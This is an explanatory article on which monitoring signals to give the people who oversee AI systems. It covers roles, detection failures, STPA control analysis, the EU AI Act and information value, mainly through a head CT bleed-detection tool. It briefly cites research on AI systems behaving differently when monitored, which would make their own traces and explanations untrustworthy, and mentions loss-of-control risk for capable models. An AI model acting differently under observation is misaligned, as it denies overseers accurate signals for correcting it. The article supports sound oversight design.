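# Choosing what monitoring information to show to the people who oversee AI systems

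## Overseers, oversight layers and the signals they depend on

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Overseers rarely see everything the system does. They see what somebody has chosen to show them, such as the system's outputs, a confidence score for each output, a log, an alert, a monthly chart or a complaint from a user. Each of these is a signal, which is any information about the system that could show an overseer whether something is wrong. Deciding who gets which signals is a separate job from making the system more accurate, because even a system that errs in one case out of a hundred needs someone who can tell which case was wrong.

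When a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans, the people who oversee the tool need different information. The tool flags suspect scans, moves them up the reading list and attaches a score. Before signing a report, the radiologist on duty has to know whether the flag on that patient's scan is right. The clinical safety officer learns little from any one scan, and needs to know whether the tool misses more bleeds than it did last spring or does badly on images from a newly installed scanner. The compliance officer needs evidence that the hospital uses the tool for the purpose that regulators approved and that staff report serious incidents. A chart of last quarter's error rates would not help the radiologist with the current patient, and the compliance officer could do nothing with the flagged images.

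According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), one of the field's open challenges is deciding which signals overseers should receive and how designers should represent them, given the AI system's task, its risks and each overseer's role. The paper's framework came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The participants came from AI, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law, according to the seminar report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at the seminar that the Act has few specifications on technical design and leaves it mainly to the developer to determine suitable measures.

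### The task layer, the oversight layer and the loop between them

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, to sufficiently reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned someone the role and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to spot an error does not count. They measure success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a dashboard that prevents no harm is a failure even if everyone likes it.

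The framework has two main parts, the task layer and the oversight layer. The task layer is what people oversee, and it consists of the task, the AI system that does it or assists with it, the system's users and their organisation. In the hospital, these are the search for bleeding, the CT tool, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the clinical protocols and image archive. The oversight layer consists of the people, tools and rules for monitoring the task layer and intervening in it, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, software that records the diagnoses, and the hours the hospital sets aside for audits.

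Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three levels within the oversight layer. Real-time oversight checks single outputs as they occur, so that someone can stop or correct errors before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases and repairs the system, for example by retraining the model or changing the protocol around it. Compliance oversight enforces law and contract. Under their formal definition, compliance officers monitor in real time, but in their CT example they work from periodic audits and incident notifications. The example is the better guide for a designer, because someone who reads audit findings every few months needs very different information from someone who watches a live feed.

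These layers describe roles, and one person may hold several. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to make a diagnosis belongs to the task layer. When she catches a wrong output, she is doing real-time oversight, and when she reports that the same error keeps coming back, she contributes to systemic oversight.

Overseers at every level follow the same loop. They monitor the task layer, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide whether to act and, if so, intervene. An intervention changes the task layer, which they then monitor again. For the radiologist, the loop may take a minute. She sees that the tool has flagged what looks like a harmless calcification, judges that an unnecessary referral could hurt the patient, decides to overrule the tool and corrects the report. At higher levels the loop takes weeks, as safety officers review how such errors accumulate, a governance committee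 limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and informs the vendor. The loops also connect, because the radiologist's correction, once logged by the software, becomes a signal for the safety officer, who may see forty similar ones from other shifts.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers need four things: the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Signals provide only the knowledge. A radiologist who receives a perfect warning but has no authority to overrule the tool cannot intervene. Signals can also weaken overseers' control over their own conduct, which for Sterz and colleagues includes the ability to keep paying attention, because hours of uneventful watching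 wear that ability down.

The framework is a conceptual proposal with little evidence behind it so far. Gaube and colleagues applied its documentation template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. That result is useful, but an exercise on paper does not show that organisations using the template prevent more harm than those without it.

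### Monitoring as a detection task

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the overseer's job. Psychologists use this theory to study how people distinguish real events from background noise. Flagging a real failure is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. The fourth outcome, leaving a sound output alone, is what happens most of the time with a good system. Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer as gathering evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who acts on less evidence will catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

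*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a Siemens Healthineers prototype for detecting bleeds, run on 2,960 head CT scans from the University Hospital of Würzburg. A bleed was present in 314 scans, of which the tool flagged 294 and missed 20. It also flagged 101 scans without a bleed, so about one flag in four was false. Typical causes of false flags were image artefacts from movement or dense bone, calcifications, and tumours with swelling around them.

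The tool has to detect bleeds, while the radiologist who oversees it has to detect the tool's wrong outputs. The tool produced 121 wrong outputs on the Würzburg scans, made up of 101 false flags and 20 overlooked bleeds. The radiologist scores a hit when she rejects a false flag or finds a bleed the tool overlooked, and a false alarm when she rejects a correct flag. The study gives some idea of how often such false alarms might happen. In 12 scans, the tool flagged a real bleed that the original radiology report, written without the tool, had missed or failed to mention. If the radiologists had seen those flags and trusted their own reading, they would have overruled a correct output 12 times. Disagreement between the tool and the radiologist is a good sign that one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

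The figure of 20 misses may also be too low. Tombach and colleagues took the written report as the correct answer and had another radiologist recheck the scans where the report and the tool disagreed. If both missed a bleed, the scan could be counted as a correct negative.

Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the signal must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

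If a network fault keeps a scan from reaching the AI server, the scan sits in the reading list without a flag, just like a scan that the tool has cleared. The radiologist would notice and understand a "not processed" mark, but nobody built one, so the failure is one of availability. The Siemens software closes this gap by returning an image marked "processing completed" for every scan in which it finds no bleed. If that image is missing, the analysis is probably missing too.

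Overseers also have to notice a signal, and an absent image is easy to overlook. Suppose the tool clears a scan with very low confidence and displays the score in a side panel. The radiologist understands the score, but she is working alone on a night shift and never looks at the panel. Tombach and colleagues note that some hospitals have seen surges in CT cases of up to 500% during such hours. They propose treating every scan with a confidence score below 60% as positive. This would help her by placing doubtful negatives among the flagged scans that a person reviews, although it would also give her more scans to check.

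In the third kind of failure, the radiologist sees the score but misreads it. The scale in the Würzburg prototype runs from 50%, for low confidence, to 100%, so a scan that the tool has cleared at 58% is near the bottom. A radiologist who assumes that the scale starts at zero will take 58% for middling confidence and move on.

These failures need different fixes. If a signal is missing, the system needs new logging or measurements. If overseers don't notice a signal, it needs better placement, alerts and priorities. If they misread it, they need training, documentation and a clear statement of what counts as a problem. A hospital that responds to a missed bleed by adding another panel to the screen has assumed that staff lacked the information. If they had it but didn't notice it, the extra panel makes it even harder to notice.

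### What there is to watch, and with what

A CT tool can fail in ways other than misreading a scan. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-4, is the broadest recent survey of what organisations monitor. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops with practitioners, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted their findings into six categories.

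Functionality monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended, such as whether the hospital's tool still detects bleeds as well as it did at launch. Operational monitoring covers the infrastructure, including whether scans reach the server and how long results take. Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system, such as whether radiologists accept wrong outputs. Security monitoring checks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, and compliance monitoring checks for departures from laws, standards and guidelines. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects, which for CT tools might include a gradual loss of skill among radiologists who seldom read a scan unaided.

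The boundaries between these categories are loose, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, when a radiologist ignores the tool because it is slow, the problem is both operational and human. Operational and compliance monitoring came up less in both the workshops and the papers. Human factors took a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. People mostly wanted to know how to measure functionality, but they were unsure what to measure for compliance. These findings reflect what practitioners and researchers talk about, so they do not establish where most harm arises.

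The signals available for this work fall into a fairly short list. The arrival times below are rough and vary with the organisation.

| Signal | Example | Usual arrival | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A "suspected bleeding" flag | With the case | The AI system |
| Confidence score | 58% beside a negative result | With the case | The AI system or a separate monitor |
| Explanation | A heatmap over the suspect region | With the case | The AI system or added software |
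| Log | A record of each output and the radiologist's response | Immediately, though people often read it much later | The AI system and hospital software |
| Telemetry | Processing times, failed transfers, patterns of use | Within minutes | Hospital or vendor software |
| Drift measure | A shift in scanner type or patient age since launch | After enough cases have built up | Monitoring software |
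| Agent trace | Every file an AI agent read, tool it used and message it sent | During the run | The agent and the software around it |
| User complaint | A note that the tool keeps flagging calcifications | Days or weeks later | Users |
| Incident report | An account of surgery that came late after a missed bleed | After a harm or a near miss | Staff, patients or the vendor |

Agent traces are the newest of these. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software as it goes, so its final output shows little of what it did. The trace is a record of each step, and it can be long and scattered. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to log activity across distributed infrastructure, and that when many agents run at once, communication delays make it impossible to capture all their states at the same instant.

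### Delay, coverage, aggregation and source

The most valuable thing to know about an output is whether it was right, but overseers usually learn this last. In a 2024 statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies acknowledge that hospitals cannot calculate a tool's sensitivity or specificity in real time, and recommend comparing its outputs with the radiologist's final report as a substitute. Rao and colleagues found the same difficulty outside medicine, where correct answers to check against often come late, cost a lot or never come.

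Drift measures partly fill the gap, because they need only the inputs. If the hospital replaces a scanner, software can detect the change in the images before anyone knows whether accuracy has suffered. In tests on real medical images, including X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) found that tracking performance alone was a poor way to discover that inputs had shifted. It also found that drift detection depends heavily on the number of images and on who the patients are, so a small hospital may wait a long time for a usable reading. A drift alert can also be a false alarm, because the tool may handle the new scanner's images perfectly well.

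How much delay an overseer can tolerate depends on what they can still do when a warning arrives. A warning is almost useless to the radiologist once she has signed the report and the patient has gone home, but the safety officer can use it just as well a week later.

Coverage, the share of cases that a signal can reach, tends to be lower than it appears. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes radiology departments relying on informal feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports. Radiologists have to label scans by hand for the audits, so most audits examine a small subset. Feedback comes only from people who choose to give it, and one participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

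Coverage can also disappear when the work changes. Some developers want AI to report normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that this would end discrepancy audits, which compare two readings, because there would be no second reading. Staff report problems with medical devices too seldom for incident reports to make up the loss. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI calls normal. This would cover far fewer cases than routine double reading but, unlike complaints and incident reports, could include cases where nobody suspected an error.

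Which failures a signal can expose depends on whether it describes one case or many. At the Würzburg rate, the tool misses a bleed about once every 150 scans. A radiologist who reads 30 scans a shift and catches every miss would see about one miss every five shifts. If the tool deteriorated until it missed twice as many, she would see about two, too small a difference to conclude anything from. Over 3,000 scans, the same deterioration would raise the number of misses from 20 to 40, which would be hard for a safety officer with the right chart to overlook. Such charts matter more as the number of tools grows. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report that their team at the Mayo Clinic has released 17 algorithms into radiology practice since 2019.

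An average can also hide a problem that affects only some patients. If the tool normally misses 6% of bleeds but misses 18% on one new scanner, which handles a tenth of the patients with bleeds, the overall figure rises only to 7.2%. A safety officer who sees only that figure may attribute the rise to chance, even though the tool misses bleeds three times as often on the new scanner. Other harms are visible only in aggregate, and Rao and colleagues raise the case of a harm spread across thousands of people that nobody could observe in any individual.

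A signal's source also matters. A tool's confidence score is its own estimate of its reliability, so whatever causes it to mistake a calcification for blood may also make it confident in that mistake. The concern is greater with more capable systems. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI systems that seem to behave differently when monitored, which would make any signal such a system produces about itself suspect, including its trace and explanations.

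Overseers can check a commercial AI tool independently even when the vendor doesn't disclose how it works. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five other models to detect bleeding and ran them beside a commercial tool on 2,919 head CT scans, using the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. All five models agreed with the tool on 1,617 scans, and the tool was wrong on 138 of those, or about 9%. At least one model disagreed with it on the other 1,302, and it was wrong on 454 of those, or 35%. Scans with disagreement are therefore worth a second look, although the tool was right on about two-thirds of them.

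Fang and colleagues correctly describe the 138 shared errors as a small percentage of all scans, but these errors deserve more attention than they get in the paper because they make up nearly a quarter of the tool's 592 errors. They also come with unanimous agreement, which is when a busy radiologist would relax. Most involved extremely faint bleeds or features that closely resemble bleeding. Separate training made the monitor independent of the tool in one sense, but the same scans were hard for both.

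The radiologist's own judgement is another source, provided she forms it before she sees the flag. The order also matters for the radiology societies' substitute for accuracy, which compares the tool's answer with her final report. If she writes the report with the tool's answer already on the screen, the report partly reflects that answer, and the comparison will tend to make the tool look better than it is.

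## Matching signals to oversight roles

To work out which signals an overseer needs, a designer can first list the failures the overseer is responsible for catching, and then the interventions the overseer has the authority to make. The designer can then identify the signals the overseer would need to decide when to make each intervention.

One failure on the list for the hospital's clinical safety officer is that the CT tool misses more bleeds on images from a new scanner. She could stop using the tool on that scanner, suspend it everywhere or ask the vendor to recalibrate it. To choose the first option, she needs the miss rate for each scanner. If she only had the authority to suspend the tool everywhere, the hospital-wide miss rate would give her most of the information she could act on. It therefore helps to decide which interventions she can make before choosing the signals, because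 the interventions determine how finely the software has to break down the data.

The documentation template by Gaube and colleagues covers the same information but follows the order in which an overseer works, with signals first and interventions last. That order suits a description of an existing system. A designer who starts with signals will probably choose those the system already produces, which may not reveal the failure.

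In their hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. The transcription is known to be less accurate when the audio is poor, and even less accurate when the applicant's first language isn't English. The hiring manager sees the fit score, but can't tell from a low score alone whether the applicant answered badly or the software mistranscribed the answers. So the manager also gets a tool that warns of transcription errors and poor audio, and can then ignore the score and judge the applicant's suitability independently.

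An intervention shouldn't go on the list just because the overseer has formal authority to make it. Gaube and colleagues also ask whether overseers have the skill and willingness to act, whether they understand the situation well enough, and whether the action is feasible at that moment, given its effort, cost and risk. A radiologist may be allowed to ask for a second opinion on any doubtful scan, but at four in the morning there may be nobody to ask. A signal telling her to get one would then be of little use, so the designer should list the interventions that remain possible even on a difficult shift.

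### Signals without authority, and responsibility without signals

Signals and roles can fail to match in two ways. The first is that a signal goes to someone who cannot act on it. Suppose the radiologist on duty gets an alert from the monitoring software that the average age of scanned patients has risen since the tool's launch. She can't retrain or suspend the tool, and the alert doesn't help her judge whether the flag on the current scan is right. The alert distracts her, and her colleagues may assume that whoever received it is dealing with the problem. Sterz and colleagues warn that some overseers have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

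As an exception to the rule, a signal can be worth sending to someone who cannot intervene, provided that they can pass it to a person who has to respond. Several Dutch cities, for example, publish registers of the algorithms they use and what they use them for. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Rotterdam Court of Auditors concluded that its city's register had no clear audience. A resident who learns from a register that software helps to decide benefit claims can do little about it alone, but a municipal ombudsman can investigate, and the city has to cooperate. Civil society groups have no formal authority, but they can put pressure on those who do.

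In the second mismatch, someone is responsible for a failure but lacks the signal that would reveal it. A hospital may make a senior radiologist responsible for auditing the tool's errors while an outside company reads the night scans. Gaube and colleagues note that such companies may use different AI systems. The senior radiologist is then responsible for errors she cannot see, unless the contract gives the hospital the company's AI records.

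Overseers need to understand the records they receive. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and point out that auditing logs only works if the audit can identify what happened. They distinguish reviewers who miss an error through an occasional slip from reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise it. A second review helps only with occasional slips.

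When someone is responsible for a problem but gets no signal about it, the mismatch is probably harder to notice than when they get alerts they can't use. People complain about unusable alerts, but they have no reason to complain about a missing signal until something goes wrong.

### Roles and signals for a head CT tool

The table condenses the head CT example by Gaube and colleagues, with each role's task put as a single question.

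| Role | Decision | Signals | Frequency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting radiologist (real-time) | Is this output right for this patient? | Flag, confidence score and heatmap; the scan itself; earlier scans and clinical information | Continuous, case by case | Ignore, override or correct the output; escalate urgent cases |
| Senior radiologists, clinical safety and quality teams (systemic) | Is there a recurring fault in the tool or in how staff use it? | Changes in alert rates; clusters of discrepancies and overrides; patterns of false and missed findings; IT tickets; processing times; near-miss reports | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents, updates or sudden changes | Restrict or suspend the tool; require updates or retraining; change protocols |
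| Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies (compliance) | Does the use of the tool still meet the law, its approval and the contract? | Adverse event reports; audit findings; evidence of use outside the approved purpose; negligence claims | Periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Require retraining; restrict use; impose sanctions; withdraw certification |

One missed bleed could appear in all three rows. The radiologist sees a report to correct, the safety team sees another entry in a possible cluster, and compliance receives an adverse event report if the patient was harmed.

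The safety team needs several signals because no single signal reveals every failure. The alert rate, which is the share of scans that the tool flags, is quick and easy to calculate because nobody has to know the right answers. On the Würzburg scans that Tombach and colleagues used, the tool flagged 395 of 2,960, or 13.3%. If a new scanner produced images with more artefacts and doubled the number of false flags, the rate would jump to 16.8%. But if the tool missed twice as many bleeds, the number of flags would fall only to 375 and the rate to 12.7%, a change that could happen by chance in an ordinary month. To detect a rise in missed bleeds, which are more dangerous than false alarms, the hospital has to recheck scans that the tool cleared.

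A cluster of overrides doesn't by itself show why radiologists are overruling the tool more often. The tool may have deteriorated and need repairs, or a few wrong flags may have made radiologists distrust it, in which case they need training.

The compliance row needs to be split between the hospital's compliance officer and the outside regulator before anyone builds a dashboard from it. The officer can restrict how the hospital uses the tool, but only the regulator can withdraw the tool's certification. The officer needs evidence about one hospital, while the regulator can act on every hospital that uses the tool and so has more use for reports it can compare between hospitals.

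### Air traffic control and insulin delivery

Air traffic control is an exception to the pattern in the CT table, where the roles with the widest view work on the longest timescales. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, AI tools predict where aircraft will fly, warn of possible collisions and recommend changes of course. Each controller watches one sector of airspace and gets these warnings for it. A supervisor watches the workload across many sectors and can merge two quiet ones or split a busy one. The supervisor needs this aggregate information during the shift, because these decisions can't wait for a monthly review.

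Controllers and supervisors also have wider authority than the radiologist, because they can disable a malfunctioning system as well as override a single recommendation. To use that authority well, they need to know the system's overall condition, including current error reports and its recent reliability. In the hospital, most of that information would go to the safety team.

Disabling the system demands more of an air traffic controller than of a radiologist. A radiologist who distrusts the CT tool can read the scan without it. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a controller who switches off the collision warnings has to take over their work at once and needs an accurate picture of the traffic at that moment. Controllers compare the AI's predictions with instruments and with flight strips, which record the details of each flight. Because controllers use these sources to catch the AI's errors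 and to work when it is off, the sources shouldn't depend on it. Many organisations also have basic backup systems with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely.

Engineers who investigate a wrong prediction need the wind estimates and route calculations behind it to trace where the error arose. A controller with two aircraft on converging courses has no time for these details.

With automated insulin delivery, the real-time overseer is usually a patient with type 1 diabetes, and sometimes a parent or school nurse. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump adjusts the insulin. Too much insulin can cause seizures or loss of consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The patient can accept a recommended dose, override it, check it with a finger-prick test, or switch off the automation.

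The patient gets the current reading, a trend arrow, and alarms that grow louder. Patients can also feel shaky or sweaty when their glucose is low, and that signal is valuable because it doesn't come from the device. If a patient lies on the sensor while asleep, the pressure can produce a falsely low reading, so someone who is woken by the alarm but feels well has a reason to do a finger-prick test. The parent of a small child has the same authority over the pump but can't feel the child's symptoms, so the parent relies more on the device and needs the test more.

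The example also shows that overseers need signals for carrying out an intervention as well as for deciding to make one. A patient learns from a high reading that more insulin may be necessary. The display also shows "insulin on board", the amount from earlier doses that is still active. Without that figure, a patient could take a full dose while earlier insulin is still working and cause the emergency that oversight should prevent.

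Clinicians handle systemic oversight, usually in quarterly reviews. They check how much of the time the patient's glucose stayed within the target range, and they can change the therapy's basic settings. However, the logs may not include exercise or illness. A clinician may see that glucose drops every Tuesday evening without knowing that the patient plays football then. Asking the patient would be enough to get this missing information.

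### Finding missing signals with a control structure

Safety engineers can look for such gaps systematically using STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model by Nancy Leveson. De Troya and colleagues explain that STAMP treats accidents as failures of control, while earlier approaches concentrated on human error, broken components or safety culture. STAMP represents an organisation as a hierarchy of controllers, which can be people, committees or machines. Each controller sends commands to the level below and receives feedback from it.

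Every controller also has a process model, which for a person is a mental picture of the thing under control. People base their decisions on that picture, so even a competent person can do something dangerous if it is out of date. For example, a pilot who thinks a climbing aircraft is descending may respond in a way that would be correct only in a descent. The purpose of feedback is to keep the picture correct.

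System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this model into a procedure. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) derives the feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities. In its example, an aircraft's brake control unit has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so its process model has to include whether the aircraft is skidding, which can be determined from wheel speeds. The flight crew has to disable the unit if it malfunctions, so the crew needs to know about its faults.

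According to the handbook, a drawing of the control structure can make some flaws obvious, including both mismatches, controllers without the feedback they need and feedback to someone who cannot act on it. To find less obvious flaws, analysts consider four ways each command can go wrong: a controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

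The next table applies these four questions to the safety officer's decision to stop using the CT tool on one scanner.

| What could go wrong | What she has to know | Signal she needs |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves the tool in use although it misses too many bleeds | How well the tool works on each scanner | Miss rate by scanner, from rechecked scans |
| She stops using a tool that works well | Whether an apparent rise in misses is real | The number of scans behind the rate, and a second expert's reading |
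| She stops using it too late | When conditions changed | Notice of a new scanner or software update before the first patient |
| She puts it back into use too soon | Whether the repair worked | The tool's results on new scans, hidden from the radiologists |

A designer could easily overlook the signal in the last row. When the hospital stops using the tool, the chart of errors falls to zero because there are no new flags, overrides or discrepancies to count. To learn whether the repair worked, the hospital has to run the tool in the background and compare its results with the radiologists' reports before anyone relies on it again.

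De Troya and colleagues used STPA on Avola, a program that applies Dutch welfare law to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for benefits. The city's register describes the program's data, the laws behind it, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. The researchers mapped the system with eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. With their help, the researchers found hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including that people could be wrongly denied benefits, that the program's performance could deteriorate and that people could be unable to contest a wrong decision. The register shows that a complaints procedure exists, but not whether people who are wrongly refused benefits manage to use it.

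The study had only eight participants and covered one program, and it identified potential hazards without measuring how often they occur. It does suggest that the quality of an STPA depends on who takes part, since an analyst can only draw a missing feedback path if a participant knows it is missing.

Researchers have also begun to apply the method to the most capable AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the hazard that safeguards no longer match what the deployed model can do. It requires the system to detect the mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Detecting the mismatch requires a signal that compares the task layer with the oversight layer, so measuring the model alone isn't enough. The CT tool could develop the same problem on a small scale. If an update let it detect strokes as well as bleeds but the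 hospital still audited only bleeds, the stroke results would go unchecked even if every number on the safety officer's screen were correct.

Feedback does not help overseers if it arrives too late to use. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to overcome because AI can act much faster than its human controllers. Manheim and Homewood make the same point with a car's fuel injection, which works too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. If an AI system works that fast, its designer likewise has to give people authority over the limits and send them signals that show whether those limits are still right.

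Because STPA considers the worst case, it produces a long list of feedback that someone might need, without showing which items would prevent the most harm. The *STPA Handbook* cautions that a feedback line in the diagram means only that the design includes that path. The information may still be late, wrong or missing when it is needed.

### Sending an alert through one person

A control structure also shows how many people receive the same signal. If two controllers can act on a process independently, either can respond quickly, but the *STPA Handbook* warns that each may assume the other has acted. A chain of command makes it clearer who should act, but the response is slower and depends more on the person in the middle.

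Kaiser Permanente, a large US healthcare provider, uses a system called Advance Alert Monitor to predict which hospital patients are likely to deteriorate. The system sends its warnings to dedicated nurses who work remotely, rather than to every physician. The nurses review the patient's record and contact the hospital's rapid response nurse if the warning seems justified.

The remote nurses decide whether a warning deserves a colleague's time, and have the records they need to do so, but they don't treat the patient. The bedside team hears about fewer patients and gets a reason with each warning. The arrangement also limits how many alerts any one physician has to handle. Its weakness is that if a nurse wrongly dismisses a warning, the physician may never know about it, so the programme needs someone to review dismissed warnings as well as those the nurses passed on.

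### What the EU AI Act asks for

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, monitor its operation for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to decide against using the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

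Together, the two articles require overseers to have both knowledge and power, which rules out both mismatches, at least on paper. They don't specify which signals would provide that knowledge. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues report on, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that the developer can either build the oversight measures into the system or leave the deployer to carry them out according to the instructions for use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

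This division of labour could cause a mismatch. The vendor designs the CT tool's display without knowing who will be on duty at a particular hospital, and the hospital chooses those people but may be unable to change the display. If the vendor assumes that a specialist in brain imaging will read the heatmap but the hospital gives the night shift to a trainee, the trainee may be unable to interpret it even though both organisations followed the procedure. The vendor could prevent this by stating in the instructions for use which role each signal is for and what that person needs to know.

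Lauber-Rönsberg also described the Act's idea of oversight as much narrower than the full range of ways people can be involved. It concerns the ability to intervene in a system's operation while it is in use. An employee or an outside party can fill the role, but the Act doesn't require private end-users to oversee the systems they use. In insulin delivery, Gaube and colleagues treat the patient as the real-time overseer, and in practice the patient is the person who can stop the pump at night. The safety of the device partly depends on the patient's attention, but the manufacturer can't treat that attention as a legal duty.

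These duties do not yet apply. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and the later date to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Who takes the blame

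Giving overseers a clear role also makes them easier to blame when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility for failures can shift from designers and organisations to individual overseers, and cite Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

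More signals can make this worse. Suppose a radiologist on a night shift misses a bleed on a scan that the tool had cleared with 58% confidence. The score was in a side panel, and she had 40 scans waiting. Before the hospital installed the panel, an investigator would have asked why nobody had warned her. Now the log shows that the warning was on her screen. The panel barely improved her chance of catching the bleed, but it made it much easier to hold her responsible. Manheim and Homewood describe the extreme case, in which an organisation includes a person only as a formality and hasn't built the system to respect that person's judgement.

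*Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Gudela Grote, Sharon Parker and Kevin Crowston, argues that control and accountability have to be aligned among the people who develop AI and those who use it. On this view, the hospital can assign the role to the radiologist, but it should hold her accountable only for what she could control. If it wants her to answer for low-confidence negatives, it has to put the score where she will see it and give her time to look again. Otherwise, whoever set the workload and designed the screen is accountable.

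The work of Sterz and colleagues supports this reply. They argue that the power, knowledge and self-control needed for effective oversight are also what make a person morally responsible. An overseer without the necessary signal lacks the knowledge, so calling her responsible doesn't make her so. Cases in which she could have had the knowledge are harder. A radiologist who switches off a useful warning because it annoys her is in a different position from one who never received it, but an investigator with only a log of what appeared on the screen won't know that she had 40 scans in the queue. To judge her fairly, the hospital would also need to record workload and interruptions.

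Alignment is harder when several organisations share control. The vendor sets the threshold for a flag, the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads, and the radiologist signs the report, so each can blame the other two when a bleed is missed. The role table helps if the hospital fills it in before anything goes wrong and includes the vendor as a separate role, with the threshold listed under the vendor's authority and the hospital's missed bleeds among the vendor's signals.

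## Measuring what a signal adds to an overseer's decisions

An STPA lists more signals than any overseer can attend to, so the designer also needs to know how much each one would improve the overseer's decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with decision theory. It defines the value of information as how much someone could, in theory, improve their decisions by using it.

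### Information value and complementary information value

The measure needs a state, a decision and a payoff. The state is the relevant fact that the overseer can't observe directly, such as whether the CT tool's output is wrong. The decision is what she can do about it, such as accepting the output or stopping it. The payoff is a number for each combination of state and decision. Accepting a wrong output might score −100, stopping a sound one −10, and a correct decision 0.

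R(V) is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the signal V. This imaginary person knows how common each state is and how often each reading of the signal goes with it. On seeing a reading, they work out the probability of each state and choose the decision with the best expected payoff. R(∅) is the same person's payoff with no signal at all, when they can do no better than make one fixed decision in every case. The difference is the information value:

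Information value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

This is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always disregard a useless signal. It is also not quite what a designer wants to know, because the overseer already has some information. Guo and colleagues therefore define a complementary information value, in which D stands for the overseer's existing decisions:

Complementary information value of V = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

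R(D ∪ V) is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees both the signal and the overseer's decision. The assumption is that information people use eventually shows up as variation in their decisions. If the radiologist already looks for calcifications, she will reject flags on them more often, and a separate calcification warning will add little to the record of her decisions. A low complementary value can therefore mean either that the signal has little to do with the state or that the overseer already uses the information it contains.

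R(D) is the payoff an ideal decision-maker could get by using the overseer's decisions, which may be higher than the payoff the overseer actually gets. If a radiologist accepted every wrong output and rejected every right one, R(D) would be perfect, because the ideal decision-maker would do the opposite each time. No signal could then have complementary value for her, even though she needs help. The measure detects missing information, so a designer needs another way to detect poor use of information the overseer already has.

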